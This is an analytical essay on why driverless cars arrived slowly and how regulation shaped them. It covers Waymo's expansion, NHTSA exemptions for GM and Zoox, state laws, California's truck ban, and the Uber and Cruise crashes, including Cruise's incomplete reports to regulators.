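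### Why the cars took so long

A car that handles ordinary streets well will still meet situations that its engineers never prepared it for. Dong and colleagues give the example of a line of cars that may be waiting in traffic or part of a procession. A person can usually tell which from the context, and the two call for different responses. In November 2026, Fortune reported that several Waymo cars had entered a freeway construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Each such event is rare, but a fleet that drives millions of miles meets rare events every day.

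Other road users pose a different difficulty, because what they do depends partly on what the car does. To turn left across traffic, a driver has to guess whether the oncoming car will slow down, and may creep forward to find out. A driverless car blocks the road if it waits for certainty and may cause a crash if it pushes in. In August 2018, ten months after Waymo removed the safety drivers from some of its minivans, there were reports that its vehicles had trouble with turns and merging into heavy traffic (SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona* (2020)).

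Companies also had to know that their cars were safe, and Smith was still telling Texas Public Radio (2017) that this would take about 300 million miles without a death. In the 2019 reporting year, all the companies testing with safety drivers in California drove a total of 2.88 million miles, according to the California DMV (2020). At that rate, 300 million miles would have taken them 104 years. Simulation helps, and by October 2018 Waymo's software had driven nearly 7 billion simulated miles (Waymo (2018)). But a simulator can only reproduce behavior that somebody has modeled or recorded.

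The cost of driverless rides fell more slowly than the price of parts. Tillemann and McCormick noted that the price of a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had dropped from perhaps $70,000 to less than $8,000, and they expected driverless rides to cost about 25 cents a mile. They were right about the sensors, but a robotaxi company also has to buy the cars, map the city, and clean, charge and repair the fleet, whereas Uber drivers supply and look after their own cars. Waymo had raised about $11 billion by 2024 and was still losing money.

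Part of the driver's job also moved to an office. When a Waymo car cannot interpret a scene, it stops and contacts support staff, though Waymo says that nobody drives the car remotely (Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020)). Remote support is much cheaper than a driver in every car if one person can look after many cars. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and that they stepped in every two and a half to five miles. At that staffing level, a driverless taxi saves little labor.

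### What disengagements show

The public record of this progress was thin, and its best-known figure, the disengagement rate, is easy to misread. Since 2014, companies testing in California have had to report every disengagement, which is when the safety driver takes over because of a failure or other concern. In November 2017, John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said these reports showed that Waymo's cars "aren't ready to roam the roads" without a human monitoring them, and he pointed out that Arizona published nothing comparable (Consumer Watchdog's *Look, Ma, No Anything Whatsoever*). Waymo's latest report at the time listed 124 disengagements in about 636,000 miles, or one every 5,100 miles.

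Simpson was right that most of Waymo's service was not ready, since the company kept safety drivers on the great majority of its rides for another three years. But the takeover rate alone could not prove it, because many takeovers would not have ended in a crash, and a car with a low rate might still fail badly in a rare situation. One company's rates over several years on similar roads are some evidence of its progress. Comparisons between companies are of little use, because freeway miles are easier than downtown miles, nervous safety drivers take over sooner than relaxed ones, and each company judges which takeovers it has to report. A company could also lower its rate by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would be dangerous.

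The DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis" (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026)). They leave out tests in other states, simulation and driving under deployment permits. They also leave out any system below Level 3, so Tesla can sell driver assistance to thousands of Californians and report zero miles. In February 2026 the department proposed to stop counting disengagements and count other events instead, including cars stuck in the road and hard braking. It defined hard braking as deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second that cuts the car's speed by 3 meters per second, on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more.

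### The companies that gave up

Uber and Argo AI both stopped developing self-driving cars, though both had worked in states that placed few limits on them. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Safety concerns and the reaction to the death partly explain Uber's exit.

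Argo AI, owned mostly by Ford and Volkswagen, began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin in May 2022, where state law permitted them. Its owners shut it down that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off." He was talking about profit and scale as much as engineering. A company whose car works on some streets can still run out of investors before the car earns anything, and no permit would have solved that problem.

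### Germany and Britain

Both countries passed laws before anyone had a service for them to govern. Germany passed a law for Level 3 cars in 2017, and Mercedes-Benz began selling the first one in 2022. Germany's Level 4 law, which took effect in July 2021, allows driverless vehicles if a "technical supervisor" can monitor them remotely and switch them off. Operators still need approval for the vehicle and for each operating area, so the law removed only some of the legal barriers. Almost four years later, the Hamburg shuttle project was still preparing to carry its first passengers. But no company had a driverless taxi service ready in 2021, and German developers have kept safety drivers in most of their trial vehicles.

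Britain began with insurance. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car crashes while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This rule has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles on a government list, and the list was still empty when Parliament replaced it with a new system in 2024.

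The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on May 20, 2024, sets up the new system. Companies will be able to get authorization for cars that drive at least as safely as a careful human, and they will be responsible for what the cars do in self-driving mode. Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages, and its main scheme was not yet in force in early 2026. The government that passed the Act aimed to start the scheme in 2026, but its successor moved the date to late 2027. To partly offset the delay, ministers said in June 2025 that they would make permits available for small taxi and bus pilots in the spring of 2026.

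In 2018 Britain's law was years ahead of driverless cars, but it may now be behind them. Waymo announced in October 2025 that it wanted to offer rides in London in 2026. It already carries passengers in several American cities, so it has a better claim to be ready than Google had in 2015. However, London's streets are different from Phoenix's, and the pilot permits could let Waymo start before the full scheme begins.

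### Waymo's growth since 2023

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and half a million by June 2026, when it had 3,871 robotaxis in ten American metropolitan areas. Lawmakers had opened most of those markets years earlier. Waymo started service in Atlanta in June 2025 and in Austin the same year, both under state laws from 2017. Arizona wrote the terms of its 2018 order into statute in 2021 (Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*) and added little to them.

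Recent changes to the rules have mostly made them stricter. Texas, which had required almost nothing, passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles (TxDMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). California's new rules of April 2026 require makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles at each stage of testing and to submit a safety case (Fredly 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo still grew tenfold. It had better software, years of experience in Phoenix and San Francisco, and a lot of money, including $16 billion raised in February 2026, mostly from Alphabet.

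Regulators still restrict part of Waymo's service. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them from May to July 2026. In November 2026, after the construction-zone incident, the California DMV barred Waymo from running cars without a driver on the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

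## Rules that did keep driverless vehicles off the road

Waymo avoided the federal exemption process by using ordinary cars. The evidence that law held driverless vehicles back is stronger in other cases. Federal standards kept vehicles without driver's controls from carrying paying passengers, California banned heavy automated trucks until April 2026, and some states still require a person in every automated car.

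### Standards written for a driver

The federal obstacle was a collection of small requirements about what a driver sees and touches, though people usually describe it as a single rule that a car must have a steering wheel.

In February 2022, General Motors asked NHTSA to waive parts of nine federal standards that kept it from building the Origin, a robotaxi for its subsidiary Cruise. The Origin had sliding doors, two rows of seats facing each other, and no mirrors, pedals or steering wheel. By the time NHTSA published the petition that July, three of the requests had become unnecessary because the agency had issued a rule in March on protecting the occupants of automated vehicles. None of the six remaining standards was about the steering wheel.

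| Subject of the standard | What it required | GM's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gear selection | A display of the gear positions | The software chooses the gear and knows which one it has chosen |
| Windshield | Wipers and washers | The sensors do not look through the windshield |
| Lights and signals | Manual switches | The software turns them on |
| Rear view | Mirrors and a camera image for the driver | The sensors see at least as well as a driver with mirrors |
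| Interior protection | Sun visors at the front outer seats | The Origin has no driver to dazzle |
| Seat belts | A warning linked to the ignition switch | The Origin gives the warning when passengers press the start button |

Zoox later needed waivers from eight standards. Five covered the same subjects as GM's, and the other three covered defrosters, window glass and brakes. The brake standard comes closest to the popular idea of the rules, because it requires a foot pedal. NHTSA confirmed to Cannon (2026, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*) that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal.

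Most of these requirements would not have helped a passenger in the Origin. Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, told a conference in July 2023 that the central issue was whether computer-driven vehicles had to meet standards that are "fundamentally about human drivers" (Carlson (2023), in *Automated Road Transportation Symposium (ARTS23) Keynote Address*).

### The petition NHTSA never decided

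GM had petitioned once before, for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without controls. NHTSA did not ask for public comments on that petition until March 2019.

| Petition | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Chevrolet Bolt without controls | 2018 | GM withdrew it in 2020 |
| Ford, automated vehicle | July 2021 | Ford withdrew it in 2023 |
| GM, Cruise Origin | February 2022 | GM withdrew it in October 2024, after 32 months |
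| Zoox, robotaxi | NHTSA announced it in September 2025 | NHTSA granted it in July 2026, ten months later |

NHTSA did not refuse any of these petitions. However, it had spent years reviewing several of them without acting, according to *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (Shepardson, 2025). Ford said it withdrew its petition because Argo AI closed, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against the review process.

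GM's request to deploy the Origin came closest to getting an answer. NHTSA put questions to GM, which replied in March 2023. Reuters' *US to decide on GM request to deploy self-driving cars* (2023) reported that on July 12 Carlson promised a decision "in the coming weeks." *Cruise Claims Wheel-Less Self-Driving Taxi Close to Getting Greenlight* (Hope, 2023) reported that in September Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told investors that approval was close and that Cruise had "tested and validated" the vehicle. After the October crash, Cruise lost its California permits. NHTSA had still not ruled when GM shelved the Origin on July 23, 2024.

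The missing exemption did not stop Cruise from testing, because GM, as an established carmaker, could test noncomplying vehicles without one, though it could not use them to run a business. In March 2023 Vogt announced that the Origin would be on public roads in Austin within weeks, and NHTSA contacted GM to discuss it, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Why GM gave up the Origin

GM's *Q2 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2024) gave two reasons for moving Cruise from the Origin to the next Chevrolet Bolt. The move addressed "the regulatory uncertainty we faced with the Origin," and each vehicle would cost much less. *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels* (Mathews, 2024) reports that chief executive Mary Barra told analysts on a call that deploying the Origin would have required "legislative change" and that it was better to remove the risk.

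The regulatory reason was serious. GM had waited 29 months for an answer, and approval would have covered only 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Barra had once said that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. If each of 5,000 Origins had earned $100,000 a year, the fleet would have brought in $500 million, or 1% of that. Exemptions could not support a business of the size GM was planning, which is presumably why she spoke of legislation and not just of a faster decision.

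But GM had stopped building Origins in November 2023, the month after the crash, when NHTSA could still have granted the exemption. Cruise told its staff that the hundreds it had already built were more than enough for now, and the pause cost GM $583 million, as Shepardson reported when the company shelved the vehicle. By then Cruise had resumed testing with safety drivers in three cities. The Origin has nowhere for a safety driver to sit and steer, so Cruise could not have used it for that work even with an exemption.

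GM's next steps are stronger evidence. The Bolt needed no federal exemption, so choosing it removed the obstacle Barra had complained about. GM still announced before the end of the year that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. Zoox faced nearly the same federal requirements and carried on.

It was also unclear whether Cruise was ready. In August 2023 the City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it had reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, up from 48 in its comments a year before. Ten of the cars had recently stopped on the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise first blamed a music festival more than four miles away for overloading its data connection, then said a pedestrian had set off the stoppage by deliberately touching a car. The fire department had filed more than 43 reports of cars getting in its way, including some that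 had driven over hoses. City officials warned that the Origin would be harder to clear from a street because nobody could get in and drive it away.

These complaints were about Cruise's Bolts, and the city had no systematic count to support them. The city acknowledged that Cruise had driven too few miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Still, an agency deciding whether to allow thousands of larger vehicles from the same company had reason to ask more questions.

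Cruise lost at most about seven months of Origin service to NHTSA's indecision. It was ready to test the vehicle on public roads in March 2023 and lost its California permits in October. If NHTSA had said yes, California would almost certainly have grounded the Origins along with the Bolts. San Francisco's reports make it doubtful that the Origin was ready for passengers in March.

NHTSA's failure to answer GM is still hard to defend, since a yes or a no would have let GM decide earlier whether to keep its production line. Regulatory uncertainty probably influenced GM's choice of vehicle, but the crash and the cost of the business better explain why Cruise closed.

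### The exemption Zoox received

Zoox had a long dispute with NHTSA over whether its vehicle could be on public roads at all. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the dispute ended in August 2025, when the agency granted an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox then gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco while its application for commercial use was pending.

By the end of July 2026, more than half a million people had ridden in Zoox's vehicles. Assuming two passengers per ride and a $15 fare, the ban on charging passengers cost the company less than $4 million, compared with the $1.2 billion Amazon had paid to buy it.

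The commercial exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and covers up to 5,000 vehicles. Zoox had 105 at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), so the limit did not restrict it yet, but it may later because Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year. Zoox also still had to meet state requirements in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides there, Smart Cities Dive reported.

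In granting the exemption, NHTSA wrote that no federal performance requirements exist for software that replaces a driver, and that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. It could ask whether the vehicle stopped as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but it could not require the software to meet any standard of driving. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained to Funk and O'Neil (2026), in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*, that Zoox had offered assurances without data.

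The same reading of the law would have helped GM, since most of San Francisco's complaints were about how Cruise's software drove. In 2022, however, NHTSA had emphasized its broad discretion to consider the public interest, including the safety of the transportation system as a whole. GM and Zoox applied under the same statute, but officials took different views of what it let them consider.

### Rewriting the standards

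Unlike an exemption, which excuses one company for two years, a change to the standard removes the obstacle for everyone. NHTSA began making such changes in earnest only in 2026.

On June 26 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that only software can drive. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as any other. The test measures that distance from the moment a foot applies force to the pedal. In a car without a pedal, it would measure from the moment the software sends the braking command. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope. An onboard system would have to control the brakes, so a company could not rely on commands from outside the vehicle.

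The law firm also points out that a pedal can be dangerous in a driverless car because a passenger might step on it by accident or on purpose. Vehicles that a person can also drive would keep all their manual controls.

NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days from its original July 27 deadline. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that until a final rule takes effect, manufacturers must fit a brake pedal or obtain an exemption. Tesla has not asked for an exemption for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. According to Axios, the company is betting that the government will scrap the rules blocking the car.

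The brake proposal was the fifth in a series. In March NHTSA had proposed to lift the requirements for wipers and defrosters in vehicles without manual controls, and another proposal covers the gear display. NHTSA also plans to revise the standards on lighting, mirrors, sun visors and warning labels. It says companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it has finished. Together, the proposals and plans concern all six standards that GM asked NHTSA to waive in 2022, though the plan for the standard on warning labels does not mention the seat belt warning in GM's petition.

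The clearest lag in the federal record is NHTSA's delay in updating vehicle standards written for human drivers. In February 2016 the agency told Google that a car without a human driver might be unable to meet those standards. It finished the rule on occupant protection six years later and proposed the change to the brake standard four years after that. It also took a decade to get to sun visors, though nobody at the agency had argued that a vehicle without a driver needs them. NHTSA did not need Congress to pass a law before starting this work.

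Companies were partly responsible for the delay. In 2023 Carlson announced a voluntary program, AV STEP, that would have offered a second route for vehicles that do not meet the standards. In return, companies would have had to report more to NHTSA and disclose more to the public. She hoped to publish the proposal that fall, but it appeared in January 2025, and NHTSA withdrew it the same day it proposed the brake change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted the program to be compulsory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join.

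Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented a national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3, 2026. Its four objectives are safety, regulatory certainty, innovation and travel across state lines, and the safety objective includes standards for how competently a vehicle drives. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* contrasts the strategy with "years of AV policy inaction" under President Biden. That criticism is fair about GM's second petition, but the first petition went undecided during Donald Trump's first term, and the Biden administration issued the occupant protection rule. The strategy is a plan, and under Liu's definition it will not count as a substantive response until NHTSA issues final rules.

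### Heavy trucks in California

California opened its roads to tests of self-driving cars in September 2014, but excluded automated vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 10,001 pounds or more. This ruled out tractor-trailers, which can weigh 80,000 pounds fully loaded. The state kept the limit when it allowed light delivery vans in December 2019. The ban applied even with a trained driver at the wheel, so it blocked work that the industry already considered practical.

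California lifted its ban on heavy-duty self-driving trucks on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A truck company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. It must complete 500,000 miles in each phase, ten times the requirement for cars, and submit a safety case.

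California's permission to test self-driving trucks with a driver on board came years late. By 2023, companies were hauling freight this way between Dallas and Houston, with the same kind of truck that California kept off its roads. The delay for driverless trucks is much shorter. Aurora began driverless runs on that route only in the spring of 2025, and it soon put an observer back in the front seat at the truck maker's request. If Aurora was ready that spring, California was about a year behind.

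The new rules will add to that. Twenty trucks, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need three months to finish one phase and six months to finish both. Permit reviews will take more time, so no company is likely to haul freight commercially in driverless trucks in California before 2027.

California's ban probably did little to slow the technology, because developers could work in Texas. The state lost the testing, and its shippers will get the service later.

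The DMV deliberately left trucks out of three successive sets of rules, in 2014, 2018 and 2019. In 2023 the legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill to require a trained person in every heavy automated truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The DMV then took more than two and a half years to replace the ban with a set of permits. The ban seems to have begun as caution, but its last years look more like slow rulemaking.

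Truck developers accepted the terms. One of them, Kodiak, praised the rules for allowing innovation while keeping strong state oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. But the Teamsters' California branch sued the DMV over the regulations in August 2026, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026). The industry says driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers, while critics say they are dangerous and will take jobs.

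### States without a deployment law

More than half the states allow deployment in some form. The July 2026 IIHS table also shows how much each of the others restricts companies.

| What state law or policy on automated vehicles provides | Where |
|---|---|
| Deployment | 25 states |
| Deployment for limited uses | Louisiana, Michigan, Virginia |
| Testing only, with a licensed driver in the vehicle | Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Vermont |
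| Testing only, with no driver on board in at least some cases | Maine, Ohio, Washington, District of Columbia |
| Nothing specific | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |

Michigan belongs nearer the top than its row suggests, because the limited use it allows is in on-demand networks, which are what robotaxi companies run. Arkansas allows deployment but requires a licensed driver on board for the first six months. Kansas also requires one at first.

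Five states, with about a tenth of the country's people, have a standing requirement for a licensed driver in the vehicle. A company with a working driverless car clearly has to wait for the law to change there. Maine, Ohio, Washington and the District of Columbia let companies test driverless cars, but their laws provide no explicit way to start a commercial service.

The fourteen states with no specific law are harder to classify. IIHS did not try to cover general vehicle codes, so an old traffic rule could still be an obstacle in any of these states. But under Smith's principle, people may do what no law forbids, as Google did when it tested in Austin in 2015.

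Officials in Virginia describe their state this way because its law covers only the pilot deployment of trucks that shield road crews. The Virginia Association of Counties says that automated vehicles are "not expressly prohibited," but that the state has not settled who oversees them, what insurance they need or how police should deal with them. All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) quotes the association and reports that Waymo cars with human drivers have been mapping roads in northern Virginia.

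A company could start a driverless service in a state that has no law on the subject and argue about the rules later, but it would risk tickets, a dispute with its insurer after a crash, and a hostile legislature. Waymo has little reason to take those risks because it can expand into plenty of cities where the law is settled. The absence of law can therefore delay a service without prohibiting it, though the delay is partly the company's own decision.

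### Stalled bills and the Teamsters

Bills to expand the use of driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Unions tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, campaigned against the bills over lost jobs, road safety and local control. The Teamsters promised to do "everything in our power" to stop such measures.

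The effect of a stalled bill depends on the law it would have changed. Bloomberg Government names four of the eight states. New York and Maryland require a licensed driver in the vehicle, so the failure of their bills kept a barrier to driverless vehicles in place. Oregon and Virginia neither expressly allow nor expressly ban driverless taxis, and the failure of their bills left that unchanged.

"Lag" is a misleading description of the New York and Maryland cases. Driverless taxis already ran in other states, the companies had asked for permission, and the unions had publicly argued against it. A legislature that votes no under those conditions has kept up with the technology and decided not to allow it. A bill that dies without a vote is more ambiguous, because a committee chair may have blocked it or the session may have run out. But when organized opponents try to block a bill and it fails,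 their opposition is the most likely reason.

The decision may still be a bad one. Passengers who would use the cars, and people whom human drivers will injure, have no organization in the statehouse comparable to the Teamsters. The companies argue on their behalf, but for their own reasons. The unions are also defending jobs, which better technology will not protect. Waymo can answer a legislator's safety objection with crash data, but evidence that its robotaxis work well gives drivers more reason to fear losing their jobs.

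Virginia's legislature is trying to deal with both objections. In 2025 it created a work group of three senators and five delegates, which voted on August 28, 2026 to recommend a phased pilot program under the state's motor vehicle department. The program would cover taxis, deliveries, buses and heavy trucks. Teamsters, transit workers, Uber and Tesla took part in the public comment. One work group member, Delegate Jackie Hope Glass, wanted a dedicated fund for workers who lose income, and another, Delegate Briana Sewell, said the vote had not dealt with workers at all.

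The General Assembly convenes on January 13, 2027. If it adopts the recommendation, companies will have to join a state program to do something no Virginia law now expressly forbids. Google accepted a similar exchange in California in 2012. Arlington County also wants a say, though local governments in Virginia probably have little power to regulate the vehicles themselves.

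## Where safety rules and reporting came late

Late safety rules can also harm people who never chose to ride in a driverless car. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Five years later a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. In each case, one can ask which rule would have prevented the harm and whether anyone already had the power to impose that rule.

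### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m. when the car hit her. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, and a safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. It is an independent federal agency that can recommend changes but not order them. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never recognized her as a pedestrian.

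| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
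| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no time left to steer around her, and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turned the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

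Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had traveled that route about 50,000 times, and the company's safety drivers told investigators that people occasionally crossed there.

Uber programmed the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could avoid the crash entirely. Otherwise it slowed gently and relied on the safety driver. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the impact speed would have been about 17 miles an hour instead of 39 if the car had braked at the software's maximum, 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, from the start of the pause. Uber also limited how abruptly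 the brakes could come on, so the real reduction would have been smaller.

The Volvo came standard with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off during automated driving because their radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggested that the two systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, ran the same model toward a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. No federal standard required emergency braking, so Uber broke no vehicle rule by disabling it.

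The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the trip and away from the road for most of the last six seconds. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

The safety driver had driven the same route 73 times without trouble. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. A safety driver therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as the software improves. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

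### What could have prevented it

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber could have prevented the crash with methods it already had. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and its software now kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying it. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no company-wide safety plan.

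Arizona's 2015 executive order required only that someone be able to direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, required companies to submit a written statement of compliance only for cars with nobody inside. Uber always had a driver on board, so it submitted nothing. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 Arizona had not changed its rules, and other companies could test as Uber had.

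Nevada's first testing regulations required two people in the car. Arizona officials could have copied that rule without knowing anything about how the software worked, but in 2016 they chose to welcome Uber by announcing that it needed no special permit.

It is less certain that an application process would have stopped Uber. On paper, the company had a phone ban, a training program and cameras, but it lacked enforcement. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that a review helps somewhat. Strongly influenced by the crash, its transportation department published testing guidance four months later, in July 2018. Companies testing above 25 miles an hour had to use a second person or give the driver extra training. Six companies applied, and the department asked each for more information before granting a permit. But applying was voluntary, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study showing which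 states' rules made testing safer.

NHTSA had issued three sets of guidance by October 2018. It invited companies to submit safety self-assessments on up to 12 subjects, but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permission to test in California.

The NTSB accepted that a performance standard for driving software would be hard to write. It recommended that NHTSA take the easier step of making the self-assessments compulsory and checking whether each company had adequate safeguards for testing. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second." This is the strongest part of the case against the agency, because a regulator can ask a company how it keeps its safety drivers alert without knowing how to measure good driving.

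### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty self-driving Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The next day Cruise staff met with several agencies. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they showed the department ended at the first stop, and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise disputed this at the time and said it had shared the full video.

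| Agency | When it got footage of the dragging | What Cruise told it |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | October 3 | Written reports on October 3 and 11 left out the dragging, and Cruise first described it on November 3 |
| California DMV | October 13, after asking for it | Staff did not mention the dragging at the October 3 meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | October 19, two weeks after asking for it | Cruise volunteered nothing |

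Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. In January 2024 Cruise summarized the firm's findings, which drew on interviews with 88 employees and contractors. Staff had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video for regulators, but transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing the end. The lawyers found that nobody had pointed out the dragging aloud, but did not find that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

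That account calls for some caution, because the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report covered almost none of the dealings between the two (Smith, 2024). The technical trouble also explains only the briefings, not why Cruise left the dragging out of a written report that was supposed to include "post-crash details," and then left it out again eight days later. Cruise eventually admitted to a criminal charge of submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

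The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. The DMV said its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and left Cruise's permit to test with safety drivers in place. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled all 950 vehicles to update their software, Newsday reported.

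The fines took much longer and were small:

- In June 2024 the California commission collected its legal maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and report on its operations for at least two years, under NHTSA's *Consent Order*.
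- In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise lost every ten hours in 2022. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

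### What a revocable permit can do

Suspending Cruise's permit had a far greater and faster effect than the fines. The DMV did not have to win a case first. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension stayed in force while it waited.

Arizona had stopped Uber even faster without any permit system, so a state doesn't need permits to halt a company after a disaster. California's system had the advantage of setting ongoing conditions that the state could enforce, including a rule against misrepresenting safety information. But the DMV could act only on what it knew. Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash, and for the first part of that time the department was evaluating the company with incomplete information.

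Andrew Miller, a mobility consultant and author, drew a different lesson at a Harvard Law School event. He said that one crash had destroyed Cruise, and argued that governments should let companies certify their own cars and make them pay for any harm the cars cause. He got several facts wrong. He said the woman was jaywalking and was dragged about 50 meters, but the DMV found that she was in the crosswalk and was dragged about 6 meters. He also said the utilities commission had revoked Cruise's license, but it was the DMV that had acted, and it had suspended Cruise's permits.

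He has a point about severity, since staff will be tempted to play down a crash that could end the business. But his remedy would have left regulators worse informed, because a company that expects to pay for an injury also has a reason to say little about it. The DMV's order deals with part of this problem by making concealment itself a ground for suspension. A better safeguard would be to send regulators the full recording automatically after every serious crash, so that they don't have to rely on a company's summary.

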